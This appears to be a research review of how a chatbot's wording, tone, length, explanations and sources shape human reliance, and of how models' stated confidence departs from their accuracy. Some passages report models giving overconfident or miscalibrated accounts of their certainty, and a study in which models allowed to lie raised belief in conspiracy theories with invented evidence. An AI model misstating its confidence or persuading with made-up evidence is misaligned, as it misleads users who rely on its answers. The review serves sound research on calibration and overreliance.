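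Zhou and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's wording affects how much people rely on its answers. In autumn 2023, they asked 25 people in the United States to imagine playing a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. Each person saw 106 questions about little-known capital cities and only the beginning of Marvin's reply to each, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on Marvin's answer or look it up later. Because participants couldn't see the answers and had little knowledge of their own, this design isolates the effect of the wording.

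Participants relied on Marvin 89% of the time when the reply began with a strengthener, 86% when it was a plain statement and 10% when it began with a hedge. These rates cover only some of the individual phrases.

| Beginning of the reply | Participants who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
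| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly confident it's" | 72% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm 100% certain it's" | 96% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

Readers evidently take the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty, so they can rely on a model's plain statements nearly as much as on its explicit claims to be sure. Of the 25 participants, 24 relied on "I'm 100% certain it's", which gives little support to Grice's suggestion that volunteering certainty can raise doubts.

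With 25 participants, each person accounts for four percentage points of a phrase's reliance rate, so the difference between "I'm sure" and "I'm 100% certain" is just two people. The difference between "It is likely" and "It is probable" is too large to dismiss in this way, since eleven more people relied on the first, although the two mean much the same. A developer who trains a model to hedge would need to test the exact phrases with readers, because near-synonyms can have very different effects.

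These percentages measure how often readers chose to rely on an answer, not how confident they were in it. Someone who thinks an answer is 60% likely to be right may decide to rely on it, and so may someone who is certain of it. A reliance rate of 86% for plain statements therefore does not mean readers thought those answers were 86% likely to be right.

### How readers adjust after mistakes

In three further settings, each with 25 new participants, Zhou and colleagues showed people Marvin's full answers over 50 rounds and gave them feedback after every decision so they could learn from experience. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so participants would finish with zero points if they always relied on Marvin or always looked the answer up. To do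 better, they had to use the wording of the answers to decide when to rely on Marvin.

In the calibrated setting, Marvin always used strengtheners for right answers and hedges for wrong ones. In the overconfident setting, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners in the first 20 rounds, such as "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" (it is Port Vila). In the underconfident setting, Marvin gave five right answers with hedges in those rounds. In the last 30 rounds of both these settings, Marvin's wording matched whether the answers were right.

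| Setting | Good decisions, rounds 1–20 | Good decisions, rounds 21–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

Participants in the calibrated setting made good decisions 97% of the time over the 50 rounds. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of answers with strengtheners and about 1% of those with hedges. Participants in the underconfident setting eventually matched that performance, but those in the overconfident setting did not.

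In the early rounds of the overconfident setting, only 66% of Marvin's strengthened answers were right, but participants relied on 81% of them. Zhou and colleagues describe this as relying on Marvin too much, but it made sense under the study's scoring system. The figures imply that Marvin gave 15 strengthened answers in those rounds, ten right and five wrong. Relying on all of them would have earned five points, while looking them all up would have earned none. Participants relied on 73% of the confident wrong answers because the wording gave them no way to tell which answers were wrong.

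The lasting harm was mostly that participants, like the people who stopped believing the confident witness, distrusted confident answers that were now reliable. In the last 30 rounds, every confident answer was right and every hedged one was wrong, so participants could make a bad decision only by looking up a confident answer or relying on a hedged one. Zhou and colleagues report that people in this setting relied on 9% of hedged answers. If that rate held in the last 30 rounds, participants must have looked up nearly a fifth of the confident answers for 14% of all their decisions to be bad.

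The researchers argue that readers form their view of a model early and find it harder to correct if the model was overconfident at first than if it was underconfident. The scoring system may explain the difference. In the underconfident setting, participants who relied on every answer with a strengthener and looked up every hedged one never lost a point. They only missed the points they could have gained by relying on the five correct answers that were hedged. They therefore had little reason to change their approach, which worked almost perfectly once the hedges became accurate.

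In the overconfident setting, the same approach lost five points early on. Participants who reacted by looking up some of the confident answers would later have missed chances to gain points but lost none, so they had little incentive to start relying on Marvin again. Zhou and colleagues did not vary the points, so this explanation is untested. But it fits many real situations, where acting on a false answer is worse than spending a minute checking a true one.

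Zhou and colleagues also suggest that overconfident errors changed how participants read hedges. Participants who had seen those errors relied on hedged answers 9% of the time, compared with 3% for those who had not. But the 25 people who saw only the beginnings of replies and got no feedback relied on hedged answers about 10% of the time. The errors may simply have kept participants from learning that hedged answers were always wrong.

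The groups were small, and participants' points didn't affect their pay. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who weren't taking the task seriously, but this may also have removed some who were trying but misread the wording. Chatbot users are rarely told after every answer whether it was right, so they would probably adjust more slowly than these participants did.

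### The same test in other languages

Speakers of some languages hedge more routinely than others, so an expression of doubt may carry different weight across languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, repeated the test in which people see only the beginning of a reply. They recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. Testing the same people in both languages separates the effect of language from differences between people, such as how trusting they are.

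Participants relied on strengtheners 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. All four rates are below the 89% that Zhou and colleagues found in English, but the two tests used different participants and phrases, so the lower rates do not show that people have become more sceptical. Participants relied on plain statements even more than on strengtheners, whereas participants in the earlier test relied on them slightly less. Bilingual participants relied on plain statements slightly less in French and German than in English.

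Japanese differed most from English. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely use phrases such as *to omou* ("I think"), so a reader may learn little from them. This could also explain why strengtheners had more effect in Japanese, where they stand out more. A developer who translated well-tested English hedges into Japanese could therefore produce wording that warns readers much less effectively.

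Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk by multiplying the reliance rate for strengtheners by the share of strengthened answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 15% of strengthened answers were wrong in Japanese and 11% in English. Multiplying by the reliance rates gives a risk of 11.7% in Japanese and 7.5% in English. These figures cover only answers with strengtheners, and GPT-4o hedged most of its Japanese answers, so they do not show that Japanese readers rely on more wrong answers overall.

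### Confident wording over flawed reasoning

Real chatbot answers usually give readers more to judge than an opening phrase. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether tone still matters when people can check the reasoning. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's explanation. Some explanations were sound, but in others the researchers had left out a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

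They then changed the tone by substituting a few words, using "might" and "possibly", for example, in hedged versions and "definitely" or "it is evident that" in confident ones. The reasoning stayed the same, so this experiment isolates the effect of tone. Participants said whether the explanation contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

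| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People were about ten percentage points less likely to report an error when the wording was confident than when it was hedged, and the effect was largest when the explanation left out a step. In the capital-city task, the difference between strengtheners and hedges was about 80 points. The tasks measure different things, but one would expect a smaller effect when readers can judge the reasoning as well as the tone.

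The percentages in the table appear to cover both sound and flawed explanations, since they average 46% and participants reported errors in about 58% of flawed explanations and 16% of sound ones. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to object to any explanation, without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. Either effect would lead people to report fewer of the errors.

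Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone reduces scrutiny but has little effect on agreement or trust. Their experiment may have been too small to detect a change in trust. Among people who saw flawed explanations, the average trust rating was 3.12 for those who missed the error and 1.99 for those who noticed it. If noticing the error accounts for that whole difference, a fall of ten percentage points in the share of people who notice would raise average trust by about 0.11, well within the experiment's margin of error.

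Participants also answered a direct question about errors before giving their other ratings. Ordinary readers get no such prompt, and many may not look for errors.

### A conversational manner

Being friendly or personal can also make a chatbot seem more credible, even if it sounds no surer of its facts. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave all of them false information in either a highly conversational style or a less conversational one. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

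People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement. A conversational style made people less likely to apply that belief. Both groups received misinformation, so the comparison isolates the effect of how it was delivered. It does not isolate the effect of expressed certainty, because a chatbot can hedge or not hedge in either style.

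The experiment also tested ways to make people more careful. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check it before continuing, and some could choose whether to click. A fourth group had no way to check. According to McVerry, the icon alone made no difference, and trust fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those given the option checked the information. They may already have had doubts, so comparing them with people who didn't click could exaggerate the button's effect. The required check is a fairer test because everyone in that group had to click.

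*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) likewise found that a warm manner made people agree more with a chatbot's wrong answers, even though they had fact-checking tools. Some users always checked and others never did. Optional tools do little for users who never check, so these users depend most on the chatbot's wording to judge whether an answer may be wrong.

### When any answer is available

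Simply having an answer in front of them can make readers overconfident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Only some participants had access to answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. These answers were almost always wrong, because the researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions.

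In one of the experiments, participants also reported how confident they were in their own answers. These are the results for those with no money at stake.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 17% | 1% |
| Questions answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 75.9 |

Without AI, people's average confidence was close to their accuracy. With AI, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 66 points. Some of the higher confidence could be because people declined fewer questions with AI, since they presumably report low confidence when they decline. But even if people in the group without AI reported zero confidence on every question they declined, excluding those questions would raise that group's average only to about 36.

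The fall in accuracy shows that some participants accepted a wrong answer from the AI when they would have found the right one by themselves. If participants had used the AI's answers only for questions they would otherwise have declined, their share of correct answers would not have fallen.

Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, those with AI consulted it less often and answered 17% of questions correctly, but their average confidence was still 73.5. In a later experiment, the researchers reminded participants of the payments before every question. Those with AI declined to answer 8% of questions, compared with 41% for those without it.

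The advice affected people even when they hadn't asked for it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summary above search results. With no money at stake, participants who saw it declined to answer 1% of questions, compared with 35% for those who did not.

All five experiments tested the effect of receiving advice without varying its tone. No group saw the same wrong answers with hedges, so the results don't show whether "I'm not sure, maybe it's green" would have left more people willing to say they didn't know. The loss of accuracy also depends on the choice of questions, since following the AI almost always meant giving a wrong answer. In ordinary use, where many of a chatbot's answers are right, following its advice could make people more accurate.

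Some participants may have copied the AI's answers to save effort, since most earned a flat £0.30. That would fit the finding that people consulted the AI less when accuracy affected their pay. Saving effort would not explain why participants felt so sure of the answers they had copied.

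## How length, detail and explanations affect readers

Most experiments on tone change a few words and keep the rest of the answer fixed. In ordinary use, a chatbot also explains its answer, and the explanation often takes up most of the reply. It could give readers something to check, or it could make both right and wrong answers look better supported. Steyvers and colleagues studied this by asking people to judge explanations that models had written.

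### What an ordinary explanation conveys

Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered trivia questions. Of the 301 participants, 122 read default explanations, which the models wrote without being told how sure to sound or how much to write.

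The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which participants never saw. The calibration gap is the participants' calibration error (ECE) minus that of the model's internal confidence. The discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus the participants' AUC.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
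| ECE, readers | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration gap | 0.160 | 0.137 | 0.024 |
| AUC, internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, readers | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Discrimination gap | 0.162 | 0.144 | 0.188 |

Given one right answer and one wrong one, readers found the right one more believable only about 59% or 60% of the time. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of such pairs. This internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

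The small calibration gap for GPT-4o mini is misleading because ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The model was mostly underconfident, while its readers' errors included a good deal of overconfidence. On a related measure that counts only overconfidence, the model scored 0.008 and its readers 0.084.

Some of the readers' overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues included an unusually large share of questions on which the models were unsure, to cover the whole range of internal confidence. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have been overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was about as accurate on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%). It also doesn't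 explain the poor discrimination, since someone who expects too much of every answer can still tell which answers are more likely to be right.

Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were hardly better at judging the answers. With GPT-3.5, their AUC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

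### Longer explanations

The other 179 participants saw altered explanations. Steyvers and colleagues had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer, each at three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34, depending on the model. The third version had no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

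Stated certainty strongly affected readers' confidence, as the studies of tone would suggest. Readers were also more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. By the researchers' analysis, these results are about four times more probable if length has no effect on discrimination than if it has one.

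Both figures are close to chance partly because the researchers assigned the stated certainty without regard to whether the answer was right. "I am sure" was as likely to come before a wrong answer as before a right one, so it didn't help readers tell them apart. Readers who saw no explanation could rely only on their own knowledge and their sense of what was plausible. Their AUC was 0.57, and a further hundred words from the model did not improve it.

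Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers process explanations shallowly and use length as a shortcut. They cite a similar finding that people are more persuaded by longer peer reviews, even when the extra length adds no information. Readers who can't assess the individual reasons may also give the model credit for offering so many. That would make more sense with a human expert, who has to know a subject to write about it at length.

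The instruction to sound unsure sometimes changed an explanation's content as well as its tone. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity (option A). Its short, unsure explanation gave a muddled reason for doubt and ended by stating that the correct answer was D. Readers who lost confidence in that answer were responding to the contradiction as well as the unsure tone. To check whether the results depended on the instructions, the researchers had models rewrite the default explanations in three tones. When they showed these versions to 81 more people, the results followed the same pattern.

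### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's stated certainty depended on its internal confidence. They used a simple rule with two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂, where p is the model's internal confidence:

- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂

For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so an explanation would express certainty only when the model's internal confidence was above 0.75. The researchers applied this rule to the existing ratings of the altered explanations instead of running a new experiment. They kept the ratings of explanations whose wording happened to fit the rule and discarded the rest.

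| Model | ECE, default | ECE, matched | AUC, default | AUC, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matching closed between about a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings they used to measure it. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' AUC was 0.649 and their ECE was 0.203, both still better than with default explanations.

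The simulation could also understate what matched wording would achieve. The participants had seen "I am sure" with both right and wrong answers, so they had no reason to give it special weight. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, people who got feedback on reliable wording soon learned to follow it almost perfectly.

Although readers became better at judging the model's answers, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Someone who learns that the model has low confidence in A still has to choose between B, C and D, and most participants didn't know enough to do that. Outside the experiment, they could have looked the answer up or asked someone. Matched wording is useful mainly because it helps readers recognize when to do so, and this experiment could not measure that benefit.

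### Detail and tone varied separately

A long answer can repeat itself without adding detail. The experiment in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* varied the amount of evidence as well as the tone, which was hedged, neutral or assertive. The less detailed responses contained one fact and one cited source, and the more detailed ones contained at least two facts, two sources and two statistics.

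The 304 participants each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. They recorded their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI response and then recorded their belief again. They couldn't choose 50, so they always had to take a side. If x is a participant's position on the scale, and a is 1 when the AI supports the claim and −1 when it opposes it, then

Belief shift = a × (x after − x before)

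Someone who starts at 30, reads a response supporting the claim and moves to 60 has a belief shift of +30. This person has also crossed the midpoint, which the researchers count separately as a belief switch.

More detail moved participants an estimated 3.7 points further towards the AI's position and multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.4. The paper gives the average shift as 11.6 points for both levels of detail, but this must be a misprint because the average over all responses was about 13.1. If 11.6 is correct for the less detailed responses, the more detailed ones shifted beliefs by about 14.7 points.

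Tone had an effect of similar size. Participants moved 10.6 points on average after hedged responses, 13.2 after assertive ones and 15.6 after neutral ones. Compared with hedged wording, only neutral wording made people clearly more likely to switch sides. This fits Grice's suggestion that volunteering certainty can raise doubts, although the researchers compared neutral and assertive responses only with hedged ones, not with each other.

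The researchers found no sign that the effect of detail depended on tone, so developers should not expect the word "might" to cancel the effect of filling an answer with statistics. Beliefs also shifted more when participants were less sure to begin with, as people usually are when they consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

In the factual task, the AI was always right. Its responses increased the share of participants on the correct side from 63% to 80%, so the extra detail helped people reach the truth. The experiment did not test whether the same detail would make false answers more convincing. It also varied facts, sources and statistics together, so only one of them may have mattered.

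### Explanations and sources for wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, with responses from a fictional chatbot named Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The responses came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither, and participants then submitted their own answers.

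| Response | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high because Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot study. For these questions, the wrong answer often looked more plausible than the right one. The useful comparison is between different kinds of response to the same questions.

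Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and agreement with wrong answers by about five. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between these increases. Explanations also made people surer of themselves when Theta was wrong, raising their average confidence from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. The share who said they would ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%. This drop may matter more than the change in agreement, because asking one is among the easiest ways to discover an error.

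Sources were more useful, raising agreement with right answers by six points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by ten. But adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that drop, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68% to 77%. Developers who want citations to work as a check might therefore put them ahead of the explanation, as Kim and colleagues suggest.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and some wrote that links alone made an answer more credible. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Most people who clicked still gave the wrong answer, even though the sources were mostly accurate and relevant. They may also have been more careful to begin with, in which case clicking helped less than the comparison suggests.

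Some explanations contained evidence against their own answers. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer in this way, compared with none of the 12 for right answers.

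People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. In the contradictory cases, detail did help readers, because they could check it against the answer without outside knowledge, but most still agreed with the wrong answer. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

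### False trust

Reasoning models can show their working, which gives readers far more to check than an ordinary explanation does. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether seeing this working helps readers. They gave high school graduates hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow the vocabulary of a solution but could not solve the problem themselves.

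Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the answers. The other four groups also saw either R1's full working (its reasoning trace), a summary of the working, an after-the-fact explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations and arguments.

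Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

False trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
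| After-the-fact explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

Half of the answers were wrong, so a reader who accepted every answer would have a false trust rate of 50%. All five groups did only a little better.

The false trust rate also depends on how often the model is wrong, not just on how well readers judge its answers. Suppose readers who saw reasoning traces still accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, but the model was right 90% of the time. The false trust rate would then be (0.1 × 54)/(0.1 × 54 + 0.9 × 75), or about 7%, even though readers would be no better at spotting errors.

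Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and after-the-fact explanations increase false trust compared with showing the answer alone, but in their data false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. They attribute this to the participants' lack of expertise, but participants in the other groups lacked it too. Traces and after-the-fact explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones the same or slightly higher.

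Arguments on both sides produced the lowest false trust, probably because they gave readers grounds for rejecting an answer as well as for accepting it. Readers who saw both sides accepted 57% of all answers, the same share as readers who saw no explanation, whereas readers who saw only arguments in favour accepted 66%. The objections to right answers could also be visibly weak. For one calculus problem that R1 had solved correctly, V3 listed slips that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but found none in the answer.

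The evidence that two-sided arguments work best is thin. Palod and colleagues write that only these arguments genuinely improved readers' ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but readers who saw reasoning traces did equally well. Both groups accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Readers who saw two-sided arguments accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw traces (47% against 54%), but they also rejected more right ones. If the difference on wrong answers is real, two-sided arguments would be the better choice where acting on an error could do serious harm. However, each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so the difference could easily be chance.

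Participants were also asked whether what they had read helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for the after-the-fact explanations and only 56.5% of the time for the reasoning traces. But V3 had written the explanations from the question and the answer, without seeing R1's working, so they could not show how R1 reached its answers. Readers' feeling that they understand a model's reasoning is evidently a poor sign that they have seen it.

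Calling a trace helpful was also a poor sign of good judgement. When participants called a trace helpful, they had accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they had accepted 36% of answers and judged 67% correctly. Participants judged the answer before rating the trace, so having just accepted an answer may have inclined them to call its explanation helpful. The result therefore doesn't prove that a satisfying trace misleads people.

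Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations brought no improvement in how well readers told correct answers from incorrect ones, whereas Palod and colleagues found a fairly large improvement from reasoning traces. The kind of question may explain the difference. A person with school mathematics can follow some steps of a derivation and notice when one looks wrong, but an explanation of a trivia answer mostly consists of further claims that the reader can't check either.

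### Whether detail is ever a sound signal

Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people favoured longer explanations, and found explanations compelling even when they had little content or included material that experts considered irrelevant. Superficial features such as fluency have more influence when readers are short of time or knowledge. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, found that Americans who used ChatGPT to check claims about the climate also tended to find semantically richer responses more credible, though reader characteristics, such as acceptance of climate science, mattered more.

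Detail is a sound signal only if right answers come with more or better detail than wrong ones. One reason to expect this is that the truth has more real evidence behind it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how much this advantage helps when a model is free to make things up. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Earlier research had suggested that such models persuade by supplying large amounts of relevant evidence.

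Costello and colleagues found that models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the conspiracy theories as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. But when the researchers told the model to provide only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting the theories, so the truth did have an advantage when the model had to use real evidence. Readers of an ordinary chatbot can't tell whether its evidence is real, because an invented statistic looks the same as a real one.

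A model that invents details can generate whichever ones are most convincing. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones. The misleading explanations increased belief in false claims and reduced belief in true ones.

Length might even be a sign of uncertainty. According to nss magazine, chatbots give longer and more elaborate answers when they are uncertain, a pattern identified in 2024 and called "verbosity compensation". If that holds generally, readers are wrong to grow more confident as an answer gets longer.

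Finding long answers and errors together isn't enough to infer this. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) describes a Purdue University study of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. The researchers found misinformation in 52% of the answers, which were also much wordier than those from human programmers. The error rate is for an old model, and a comparison between ChatGPT and people can't show whether ChatGPT's longer answers were wrong more often than its shorter ones.

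Models make more errors on hard questions, which also tend to need longer answers. Even among one model's answers, length and error could therefore be correlated without either depending on the model's uncertainty about a particular answer. A better test would compare several answers to the same question to see whether the longer ones are less accurate. Readers usually see only one answer, so they can't tell whether it is long because the subject requires it or because the model was unsure.

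## How far models' wording departs from what they know

Tests since 2023 have repeatedly found that models don't keep firm wording mainly for correct answers. If they did, it would do little harm. The measured size of the problem depends on how difficult the questions are, and on whether researchers score a model's wording or the confidence ratings it gives on request.

### Hedges are rare unless someone asks for them

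The phrases Marvin used in the trivia game came from a survey of what real models write. Between June and November 2023, Zhou and colleagues asked nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA 2, 284 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They phrased the request in 49 ways and collected about 125,000 answers. One version gave only the question, and the others also asked the model to explain its thinking step by step, to express its certainty, or to do both.

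With the simple prompt, only 5% of answers contained a hedge or strengthener. Asking for step-by-step thinking raised this to 16%, and asking about certainty raised it to 65%. People rarely hedge on multiple-choice tests either, so the 5% figure may understate how often models use such wording in ordinary conversation. But ChatGPT hedged almost as rarely in the *Columbia Journalism Review* test of March 2025, which required written replies.

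The 2023 models used strengtheners in 20% of answers and hedges in 14%. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, while guessing would score 25%. Zhou and colleagues also report that 17% of all wrong answers contained a strengthener, which implies that about 45% of answers overall were right. On average, a strengthener should therefore have raised a reader's estimate of the chance that an answer was right only from 45% to 53%, but people in the trivia game relied on strengtheners nearly every time.

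Hedges were more informative, since answers that contained one were about 13 points less likely to be right. But the markers still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an implied AUC of about 0.60 among answers that contained either kind.

### Confidence ratings in 30 models

Counting hedges does not measure a model's internal confidence. In an August 2026 study of 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families, Zhang and colleagues measured internal confidence but compared it with the models' self-ratings, not their ordinary wording. They measured the correlation between the ratings and output probabilities, the gap between the two, and how well the ratings matched accuracy.

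| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between rating and output probability | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between rating and output probability | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| Calibration error (ECE) of the rating | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The difference in correlation could be due to chance, and the difference in distance is small. The difference in calibration error is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. Instruction tuning therefore seems to leave the ratings about as weakly related to the model's computation as before, but further from its accuracy.

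Averages can make models' ratings seem more closely related to their probabilities than they are. When Zhang and colleagues averaged ratings and probabilities for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation across those averages was 0.48, against 0.135 across individual answers. Much of the 0.48 arises because instruction-tuned models tend to be higher than the other models on both measures. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between the averages was about zero. A developer who looked only at the pooled averages might conclude that ratings reflect internal confidence, but users judge individual answers, where the correlation is much weaker.

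Models' confidence ratings match their output probabilities poorly partly because the numbers barely vary. Smaller base models mostly rated their confidence 8 or 10, and the output probabilities of larger instruction-tuned models were often close to 1. If nearly every rating is 9 and nearly every probability is 0.99, neither helps much in predicting the other. Larger base models gave more varied ratings that followed the probabilities more closely, but larger instruction-tuned models showed no such improvement.

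Confidence ratings also change in response to things that have no bearing on the answer. Opening the prompt with criticism, approval or irrelevant text raised the ratings and weakened their link to the output probabilities. Asking the models to base their ratings on those probabilities made no significant difference. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had three models from 2024 answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. The ratings shifted in line with stereotypes, but accuracy stayed the same.

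Even when the ratings are a poor guide to any one answer, they may still help a system choose among many. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, answer each question 16 times. Picking the most common answer gave an accuracy of 73.1%, and weighting each vote by its rating raised this to 78.3%. The result covers only one model and one set of tasks.

### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

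The claim that most models are overconfident needs qualification. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They registered their main analyses in advance, which makes selective reporting harder. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%.

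Models were overconfident on some question sets and underconfident on others. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%, and when judging whether someone else's answer was true. On science questions and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, every model except the small Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident. The overall overconfidence of nine points therefore depends partly on the mix of questions, and would have been smaller with more reading comprehension.

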